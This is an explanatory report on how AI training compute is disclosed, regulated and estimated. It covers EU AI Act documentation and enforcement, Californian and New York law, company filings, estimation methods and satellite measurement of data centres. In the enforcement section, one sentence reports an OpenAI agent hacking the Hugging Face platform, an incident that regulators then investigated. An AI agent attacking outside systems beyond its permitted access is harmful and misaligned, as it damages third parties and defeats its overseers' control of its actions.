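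Regulators receive these details only if they ask. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), developers complete the documentation by the time they release the model, keep it up to date and retain old versions for ten years. The AI Office must give a legal basis and a purpose for each request, and can ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what developers hand over, and the code only encourages them to consider publishing some of the documentation.

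Companies that build on a model can learn about its modalities more easily, because the developer must give them this part of the documentation without being asked. It includes any maximum size for each kind of input and output. If they need more information to understand the model's abilities and limits, they can ask for it, and the developer normally has 14 days to answer. A company planning a voice product can therefore find out whether the model itself accepts audio.

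### Adding audio to another company's model

A company that modifies someone else's model can take on the developer's duties. The guidelines set the threshold for the modification's compute at a third of the compute used to train the original model, which is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1.

If a company downloads the largest Llama 3.1 and trains it on a trillion tokens of audio to understand and produce speech, the extra training takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at roughly six operations per parameter per token. That is about 6% of the compute used to train the original model, so Meta remains the only provider. To become a provider too, the company would need to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens, or nearly 60 million hours of sound at 25 tokens per second. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently big enough to do this.

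The company can do this calculation because Meta published its training compute. If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the company would reach with 1.4 trillion tokens of audio. The larger the original model's compute, the further this substitute falls below a third of the actual figure. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third is 10²⁶ FLOP, thirty times the substitute. Customers who modify a model can therefore take on legal duties that they would have avoided if the developer had disclosed its compute.

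A modifier that exceeds the threshold must document its changes and the new training data, but not the original model. If the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

The rule applies only to modifications by others. If Meta added audio to Llama 3.1 itself, the extra training would count as part of the same model's lifecycle, and Meta would have to update its documentation. A company could also connect Llama to separate speech models without changing its weights. It then wouldn't have modified Llama, even if the product sounded the same to users. Either way, synthetic speech now has to carry a label and a machine-readable marking, under transparency rules described in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

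### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A few days before these powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff.

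The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received more questions, about their extra duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The recipients included developers that had not published the required summary of their training data.

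Virkkunen didn't mention training compute. The Commission has since focused on safety incidents, such as an OpenAI agent's hack of the AI platform Hugging Face in July. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the incidents as the law's first real test. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about them.

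None of these accounts describes a dispute over a compute figure, so it is still unclear how strictly the AI Office will apply the 30% margin or the rule on discarded data. Under draft Commission rules, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A developer could therefore be fined for an understated figure long after the model has gone out of use.

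### California, New York and the federal government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, it must publish a transparency report on its website by the day of release. The report must give the model's release date, supported languages, output modalities, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card that contains all the required information meets the requirement.

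SB 53 doesn't require the report to include a compute total, although training compute determines whether the developer has to publish a report. If a developer states that a model is a frontier model under SB 53, readers can conclude that training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A report alone doesn't prove this, because developers were publishing system cards before the law required them and also publish them for smaller models.

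SB 53 is more useful on modalities, but it only makes developers list the model's outputs. A report that lists "text" may describe a model that reads only text, or one that also accepts audio and video. A developer that adds speech output to an existing model probably has to publish a new report, because the law requires one for a "substantially modified" model, though it doesn't define that term. The ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, so an exaggerated chip count would usually fall outside it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

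New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 made it resemble California's law, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the same revenue test for large developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It doesn't require them to publish their compute either.

The federal government came closer to collecting compute figures directly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies also had to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, as Erben and colleagues describe. About 50,000 H100s reach that speed on 8-bit numbers, so the cluster that trained Astra would easily have exceeded the threshold. The Commerce Department proposed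 a rule for quarterly reports in 2024 but never finalised it, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

No federal requirement has replaced it. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. That access lets officials test what a model can do, but it doesn't give outsiders a compute figure.

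### What company filings add

Securities law gives outsiders another way to learn about compute. In the United States, a company that offers shares to the public must file a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks, and must attach the contracts on which the business substantially depends. Investors can sue over a material falsehood in the final prospectus, so a company has more reason to be careful there than in a launch post. But the disclosure rules are meant to protect investors, so they require information about money and commitments, and a company will include a FLOP total only if it thinks investors need it.

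A company's filing can also reveal information about its customers. In its 2026 prospectus, SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, disclosed a contract to supply computing power to Anthropic. This is valuable evidence because Anthropic discloses so little, but the contract can't show how much of the rented capacity goes into training any one model.

SpaceX also deleted a cost figure from a draft of the prospectus. The deletion doesn't show whether the figure was wrong, out of date, or accurate but commercially sensitive, and the company hasn't vouched for it in the version that investors rely on. The figure can still help test an estimate made by other means, as long as anyone who cites it mentions that it came from a draft.

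Companies can also black out contract terms that are not material and that they normally keep private. Chip prices and quantities are likely candidates, so a reader may learn that a contract exists and how long it lasts without learning how much hardware it covers.

In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This claim about capability is more reliable than the same claim in an interview because the filing has legal consequences. It doesn't help readers estimate training compute, because the share of code a model writes has no known relationship to the number of operations used to train it.

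### How a regulator could check a declared figure

The simplest check that Erben and colleagues propose is to calculate training compute in two ways and compare the results. One method uses the chips and how long they ran, and the other uses the model's parameters and training data. They recommend that developers report both results. The Commission's guidelines let developers choose one method, but the documentation form includes most of the inputs for the other, so the AI Office can do that calculation itself.

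Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on its hardware records, but its form lists 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which imply 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The declared figure is below the EU threshold, while the calculated figure is nearly double the threshold. According to the study, however, honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and only a gap of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of non-compliance. The AI Office could demand an explanation, but it couldn't prove from these figures alone that the developer had cheated. The check is therefore weakest for models close to the threshold, where a developer gains most from understating its compute.

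Even a very large gap can have an innocent explanation. Open Athena's big Marin model uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters at a time. A regulator who used all the parameters to estimate training compute would get 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its 18 trillion tokens. Using only the active parameters gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 23 times less and below the threshold.

Energy use provides a third estimate. On H100s at 40% utilisation, 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 3,400 megawatt-hours at the servers. If the developer in the example had recorded 7,000, that would support the higher figure. Developers may leave the energy entry blank if their cloud provider won't supply the data. All three checks use numbers from the developer, so a developer that falsified its records consistently would pass.

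Cloud companies could supply independent evidence. For billing, they already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. A regulator could use these records to calculate the most compute a training run could have used. More detailed records, such as the data traffic between chips, could help distinguish training from other work. Erben and colleagues see the main obstacles as legal. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the Act lets the Commission demand a cloud company's records. A developer could also split its training among several providers. The method adds little for a company like Google, which runs its models on its own cloud. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud providers for records as proof of compliance.

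Models trained with more compute generally score higher on tests, so a regulator could also investigate any model whose scores seem too high for its declared total compute. This could expose a large omission, but distillation makes false alarms likely. A small model trained on the outputs of a strong "teacher" model may score far above others of its size, and the EU rules allow its developer to leave the compute used to train the teacher out of the count.

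If a developer declares nothing, the regulator has no figure to check. The study proposes looking for companies that have enough hardware to cross the threshold. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering, and chip sellers could report big orders. Regulators could combine this information with satellite images and public announcements to map large clusters. The search is manageable because relatively few organisations have clusters of the necessary size, but owning one doesn't prove that a company has trained a particular model.

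The most thorough method would be for chips to log their work for inspectors to read, but the technology isn't ready, and governments, chipmakers and cloud companies around the world would need to cooperate. Employees can already report what they know. EU law protects whistleblowers who disclose breaches of the Act, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a reporting tool for them. An engineer who worked on a training run could tell the AI Office about a second set of records, which inspectors would not find by comparing the developer's own figures.

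## Estimating a model's training compute from partial information

Few developers publish the total FLOP used to train a model, but outsiders can estimate it from the model's design and data, from the hardware that trained it, or from its test scores. Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models, prefers these methods in that order because each requires more guesswork than the one before.

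| Method | What it needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations | Active parameters and training tokens | 10 to 20% for pretraining |
| Hardware | Number and type of chips, time, number format, utilisation | About 25% if only utilisation is unknown; a factor of three or more if the time is unknown too |
| Benchmark fitting | The model's scores, and the scores and compute of similar models | A factor of three or more |

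### Counting operations

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the results. Each parameter therefore accounts for two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Some sources count the pair as a single operation, which halves their totals.

Training has a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, and a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic. At every layer, the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each calculation is about as big as the forward pass. That makes two operations per parameter going forward and four going back, or six for every token:

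C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute in FLOP, C, can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest Llama 3.1, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's published total is the same, but this isn't an independent check because Meta probably used the same formula.

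The formula leaves out the part of the attention mechanism that compares each token with the ones before it, and this work grows with the length of the text. Nvidia's benchmarking guide for Llama 3.1 405B puts the computation for one 8,192-token sequence at 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 9% more than the 1.99 × 10¹⁶ the formula gives. At 131,072 tokens, the longest sequences Meta used, attention would more than double the computation per token. Meta used long sequences only in a late stage of about 800 billion tokens, so they add little to Llama's total.

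D is the number of tokens the model processed, which can be much larger than the number in the dataset. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. Using the dataset's size instead would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

Counting every parameter in P can also make the estimate too high, especially for small models. The original 2017 Transformer had 213 million parameters, but about 62 million of them were in tables that convert words into numbers, and looking up a value in a table takes almost no arithmetic. Epoch AI calculated the model's compute layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, whereas the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ with all the parameters included. In Llama 3.1 405B, the equivalent table holds only about 0.5% of the parameters.

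### Mixture-of-experts models

Llama 3.1 is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. Many of the largest open-weight models of 2026 are mixture-of-experts models instead. Their layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model that uses 16 of 896 experts at a time.

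P has to be the number of active parameters, because experts that the router doesn't select for a token do no arithmetic for it in the forward or backward pass. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, so using the total would overstate its training compute by a factor of 27.

*ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula this way to fifteen open models. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, but only 13 billion are active, and training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-8B, a dense model with only 8 billion parameters, took more compute, 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

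DeepSeek's largest model of 2026 shows how far the method goes with published figures. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, and pretraining used 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4-Pro has four times as many parameters as the largest Llama 3.1 model but took about a quarter of the pretraining compute. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, used an estimated 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

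The estimate for V4-Pro is 3% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the formula isn't accurate enough to show whether the model is above or below it. Another trillion tokens of ordinary training would close the gap. DeepSeek also put V4-Pro through long post-training that the 33 trillion tokens don't include, so its total training compute is probably above the threshold.

### Estimating from hardware

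The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, *Llama 3.1 8B*, covers the whole family despite its title. It gives the number of chips and the training time as a single product, which is 30.84 million H100-hours (1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds) for the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta trained the model with 16-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, half its 8-bit speed. At that speed, the chips would have performed 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP over the reported time.

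Counting operations gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the implied utilisation is 3.8 ÷ 11.0, or about 35%. Meta reports 38 to 43%, but that range covers only the time when the job was running. It also says that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. Multiplying the range by 90% gives roughly 34 to 39%, which includes the 35% estimate, so Meta's paper and model card are consistent.

A reader who had only the GPU-hours would have to assume a utilisation. Epoch AI's usual range of 30 to 50% gives 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which includes the right answer. Mistakenly using the 8-bit peak speed would double the estimate, and mistakenly using the total at the bottom of Meta's table, 39.3 million GPU-hours, would add the time spent on two smaller models.

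Developers often don't report the number format used in training. When they don't, Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic on any chip that has dedicated circuits for it. That assumption was safe for Llama 3.1 but would be wrong for MiniMax-M2, a Chinese model that Denain and Wu record as trained in 8-bit.

Utilisation figures are scarce as well. Epoch AI studied 63 frontier models released since 2018 and had utilisation estimates for only 22. The appropriate utilisation range depends on the chip. For pretraining on the H800, Denain and Wu used a lower range than Epoch's usual one because that chip moves data more slowly than the H100.

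### Why the size of the cluster isn't enough

Suppose a company announces a cluster of 100,000 H100s and, some months later, a model trained on it. The table shows two possibilities, both at 40% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chips used for the run | Length of the run | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 33,333 | 30 days | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The shorter run used a third as many chips as the longer run for a third of the time, so it used a ninth of the compute. Its total was slightly below Llama 3.1's, while the longer run's was well over the 10²⁶ threshold in American state laws. With 8-bit arithmetic, both totals would double.

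A training run may not use every chip in its cluster. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 GPUs, but Llama 3.1's pretraining used "up to" 16,000 of them, and Meta's list of configurations includes one with 8,192. At 16,384 GPUs throughout, the reported GPU-hours would have taken 78 days. Someone who knew the length of the run but assumed it used the whole cluster would overestimate the compute by half.

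Bigger clusters also explain less of the growth in training compute than announcements suggest. Epoch AI finds that, since 2018, the number of chips frontier developers use per run has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year, chip speed by 1.4 and run length by 1.5. On these figures, the number of chips accounts for only about 40% of the growth.

Training runs have a rough economic limit on their length, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that starting later becomes the better choice once a run would last more than 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of about 6 to 14 months. If a company discloses the chips but not the dates, nine months is a reasonable upper limit on the run's length.

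### Estimating from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses neither a model's design nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It collects models with known training compute and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then uses the curve to find how much compute usually goes with the undisclosed model's score. Epoch AI repeats this for many benchmarks, checks whether the results change much when it leaves out some of the scores, and adjusts for anything it knows about the developer's hardware.

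A simplified version with one benchmark shows where the errors come from. The Llama 3 paper reports scores on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The formula gives the compute figures for the two smaller models, using 15 trillion tokens for each.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ARC Challenge score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 94.8% |
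| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 96.9% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 96.7% in the same comparison, which would put its training compute at roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A score one point lower would have put it at about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Near the top of a benchmark, scores rise very little as compute increases, so a few more or fewer correct answers can double or halve the estimate.

Nvidia disclosed that it trained Nemotron-4 340B on 9 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. This allows a direct test of estimating compute from a model's score. Based on the Llama figures, Nemotron's score of 94.6% corresponds to only about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the true amount.

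Using many benchmarks reduces the noise from any one of them, but it doesn't help if the model learned more from each operation than the models used to fit the curve. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, a curve based on models two years older would overstate a new model's compute by a factor of about nine. Kimi K3's developers say it scales about 2.5 times more efficiently than Kimi K2, so a curve that fitted K2 perfectly would overstate K3's compute by the same factor.

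For this reason, Epoch AI tries to fit the curve only to comparable models. When it estimated the training compute of leading models from 2024, it left out models less efficient than the Llama 3 family. Within a single family, the relationship can be quite precise. Before training the 405-billion-parameter Llama, Meta forecast the model's ARC Challenge score from its older Llama 2 models and from small models trained with at most 10²² FLOP, and the forecast was only slightly too low. The method also depends on honest scores, since inflated scores raise the compute estimate.

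Estimates made this way can't be used to study how compute affects scores, because they already assume a relationship between the two. If a developer finds a better training method and reaches 95% with 10²⁴ FLOP, when the curve associates that score with 7 × 10²⁴, the estimate will be 7 × 10²⁴, and the model will sit exactly on the curve in a chart of scores against compute. The data won't show the improvement in training, and the link between compute and scores will look tighter than it is. Epoch AI records which method produced each estimate so that researchers can filter these out.

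### How far to trust an estimate

Epoch AI gives the entries in its database one of three grades. Each stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. For an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP, the ranges are:

| Grade | Margin | Range for an estimate of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | Within 10 times | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ |
| Speculative | Within 31 times | 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

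The "Speculative" range spans a factor of almost a thousand. A model with that grade and an estimate of 10²⁶ could have used well under the European threshold or thirty times the Californian one.

An estimate counts as "Confident" if the developer reports the inputs, or if the only missing input has a narrow range, as utilisation does. Llama 3.1 and the pretraining of DeepSeek-V4-Pro easily meet this standard. One grade covers a model's compute, parameters and dataset size, and it reflects the least certain of the three, so a low grade doesn't always mean the compute figure is uncertain.

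Epoch AI's example of a "Speculative" entry is GPT-4, a closed model whose training time and hardware Epoch had to estimate from second-hand reports. OpenAI has disclosed more about GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch's criteria can show how much that helps. OpenAI and Nvidia have between them confirmed more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs for pretraining. Each has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit.

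The length of the run, the utilisation and the number format are all unknown. A 30-day run at 30% utilisation in 16-bit would come to 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A nine-month run at 50% in 8-bit would come to 5.8 × 10²⁷, thirty times as much. The geometric midpoint of that range is about 10²⁷, within a factor of six of both ends.

This calculation justifies rating an estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP for Astra's pretraining "Likely" rather than "Speculative". Even the low end is above every compute threshold now in force. The weakest assumption is that OpenAI used all 100,000 GPUs throughout, because companies tend to announce the peak number. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but OpenAI has given no figures for it.

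### What a figure for the final run leaves out

A figure for the final run leaves out experiments, synthetic data, some or all of the reinforcement learning, and any runs that failed.

Experiments vary widely in how much compute they use. To choose the size of Llama 3.1, Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each. A hundred runs at the top of that range would have used less than 3% as much compute as the final run. Meta also trained sets of small models on different mixtures of data, then trained a larger model on the most promising mixture. Companies also run experiments that use far more compute, and some train large models that they never release.

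Generating synthetic data can take as much compute as the final training run. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The largest has 23.6 billion active parameters, excluding its output layer, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens before post-training, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. That gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training, or 2.6 × 10²⁴ with the output layer included.

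Generating a token needs only a forward pass, so it takes two operations per active parameter of the generating model. If that model had 100 billion active parameters, an invented figure, generating 10 trillion tokens would have taken 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as the training itself. The university used its synthetic data for several of the six models, so there is no obvious way to divide this compute among them.

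In reinforcement learning, the model first writes an attempt, which takes two operations per parameter for each token, and then learns from it, which takes six. If the developer uses every attempt once, that makes eight operations per parameter for each token the model learns from, and more if the developer discards some attempts. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 760 billion tokens of attempts would be enough to push the model's total training compute over 10²⁵ FLOP.

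That work may also happen in models that users never see. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. (These experts are whole models, unlike the blocks inside a mixture-of-experts layer.) The K2-Horizon team trained five experts, then merged their weights in a few minutes, so a compute figure for the merge alone would leave out nearly all of the work. The team's timeline shows 4.7 days of reinforcement learning for the largest model, but this understates the work because some of the experts trained at the same time.

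Failures affect estimates from GPU-hours and from token counts differently. Llama 3.1's pretraining stopped 466 times in 54 days, and after a crash the chips had to repeat the work done since the last saved copy of the model. GPU-hours include this repeated work, while a token count doesn't. Neither includes a run that the developer abandons. Training broke down when the K2-Horizon team first tried reinforcement learning in mathematics on a late version of its smallest model. The team switched to alternating between mathematics and coding, and the final model's token count leaves out the failed attempt.

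### Research spending compared with final runs

Denain and Wu give the best idea of how much research and development compute spending goes to things other than final training runs. They found that final runs took less than a quarter of this spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $500 million out of $5 billion on final runs.

The two Chinese companies disclosed roughly a year of spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026: $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu used the hardware formula in reverse, dividing each model's FLOP by the chips' realistic speed to get GPU-hours. They then multiplied the GPU-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those prices, Llama 3.1's 30.84 million GPU-hours would have cost $46 million to $93 million. Denain and Wu compared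 each company's spending with the models it released a quarter later, since the computing comes before the launch.

MiniMax's share is the least certain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops from 22.6% to about 12%, close to the other two. Z.ai's true share may be lower than 12.3%, because its reported spending leaves out the hardware it owns.

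Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their money on final runs, since they can copy what already works instead of experimenting. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The finding that companies spend less than half of the money on final runs seems better supported, because it holds for companies of very different sizes in two countries.

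The shares cover a company's whole research programme over about a year, including work on later models and unsuccessful ideas, and they measure spending rather than operations. Multiplying a model's final-run compute by ten therefore doesn't give that model's total compute.

### Proposed accounting rules

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends counting only end-to-end training and excluding recomputation and discarded branches of development. In recomputation, a developer saves memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and calculating them again for the backward pass. If it does this for the entire model, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token, a third more than the six in the formula.

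Casper and colleagues regard these exclusions as loopholes. They propose that developers count all the compute they use to develop a model, with two main exceptions. One is for open models and data that others have released for free. To stop a company from publishing a half-finished model and then leaving it out of the count, regulators could still include anything that company released in, say, the six months before the project began. The other exception is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, because counting it would penalise developers for being careful.

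Under their rules, the compute for K2-Horizon's synthetic data would count. Under the EU's it wouldn't, because the university has made the data public.

Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for compute and cost. Synthetic data takes a lot of compute but little money, while data written by people is expensive but takes little compute, so a developer could stay under a single threshold by switching from one to the other. Their proposal would let developers estimate where exact records don't exist, but would require an itemised report that an auditor could check.

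The broad count is harder to game by relabelling work, but much of a company's research benefits several models, and somebody has to decide how to divide it among them. Casper and colleagues partly acknowledge this weakness. Two honest companies could divide similar research differently and report very different totals. The itemised report is the best solution, because readers could add up the same items for both companies. Without one, deciding what to count can change the total far more than deciding whether to estimate it from parameters or GPU-hours.

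## Measuring a data centre from outside

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's chip count from its cooling equipment, which is hard to hide even when the developer keeps the count secret. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside gives a rough measure of the power inside, and the power gives a rough measure of the number of chips. Epoch AI publishes a detailed method for getting from a satellite image to a number of H100-equivalents, along with its error rates. Each step adds some error.

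### Finding the site

Epoch usually finds a data centre by starting with a company announcement, news story or social media post that names a city or county and then searching images of that area, rather than by scanning the globe. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked over the county and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. Epoch has also found sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio, it came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

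From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch looks for a combination of three features:

- **Cooling equipment** appears as rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators** stand in rows along the building and have no fans on top.
- **A substation**, which connects the site to the grid, looks in the United States like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables.

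A large building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Visual cues like this work best in the United States, because companies in China and the United Arab Emirates often put substations indoors, where satellite images don't show them.

Local paperwork can give a data centre's exact address but may not name the company. The permits for Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, are in the name of Westwood Solutions LLC, so a search of the state's records for "Google" could miss the site. *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha*, a report by the local broadcaster 3 News Now, identifies Westwood as Google's representative.

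### Dating the construction

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Each pixel covers about ten metres, and a new image arrives roughly every three days, although clouds spoil some. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Images that sharp are less frequent, and a recent one can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

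Epoch AI assumes by default that a data centre building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, to allow time to install the racks and network. If the cooling or power equipment still isn't in place by then, it uses a later date. For a planned Stargate campus in Texas, it adds six months to the completion dates that the builders filed with the state.

Closer images sometimes show that a building is in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia, China, this way. In March 2026, one building had its cooling towers, but no water vapour was rising from them and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch didn't count it as fully operational. By 12 May, cars were parked outside and some of the fans had coloured smears on them, which moving blades leave in satellite images, so Epoch counted the building as operational.

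Images can also be used to check a company's timetable. In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman and would have it running by the third quarter of 2025. An image from the day before the announcement confirmed that work had begun. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found that the builders hadn't finished the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its original timetable was too optimistic. By April it was giving December 2026 as the completion date for the initial phase.

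Companies also define "operational" differently. Some count a site as operational from the day it first draws power for operations, others from the day its computing cluster comes online.

### From cooling equipment to power

To convert cooling equipment into power, Epoch uses a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates how much heat a unit can remove from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas do the rest:

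IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is needed because the cooling system also removes heat from lighting and power supplies, which IT power doesn't include. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power, with a default of 1.2 for the giant cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, but that is a yearly average, and cooling systems work hardest on hot days.

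Epoch illustrates the model with a building at Google's Omaha site. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. Epoch then checks this against a state permit, which puts the flow of water through the towers at 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's convention, every 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one "ton" of cooling, and one ton removes 4,396 watts of heat:

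144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but they describe different equipment. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), the permit document from Nebraska's environment department, gives a total of 144,480 gallons per minute for 14 towers at two buildings. Seven towers would circulate half as much water and remove about 106 MW of heat. Either the model's estimate of 210.5 MW covers both buildings and Epoch's caption is wrong, or the estimate is about twice the true capacity.

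Other evidence supports the lower figure for one building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site's entry in the database, gives each building 79 MW of IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, that comes to 95 MW of total power per building, which 106 MW of cooling would cover. Google's site across the river in Iowa also has seven towers per building, and Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* gives three buildings there a total of 237 MW, or 79 MW each. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data centre projects, lists the first Omaha building at 87 MW.

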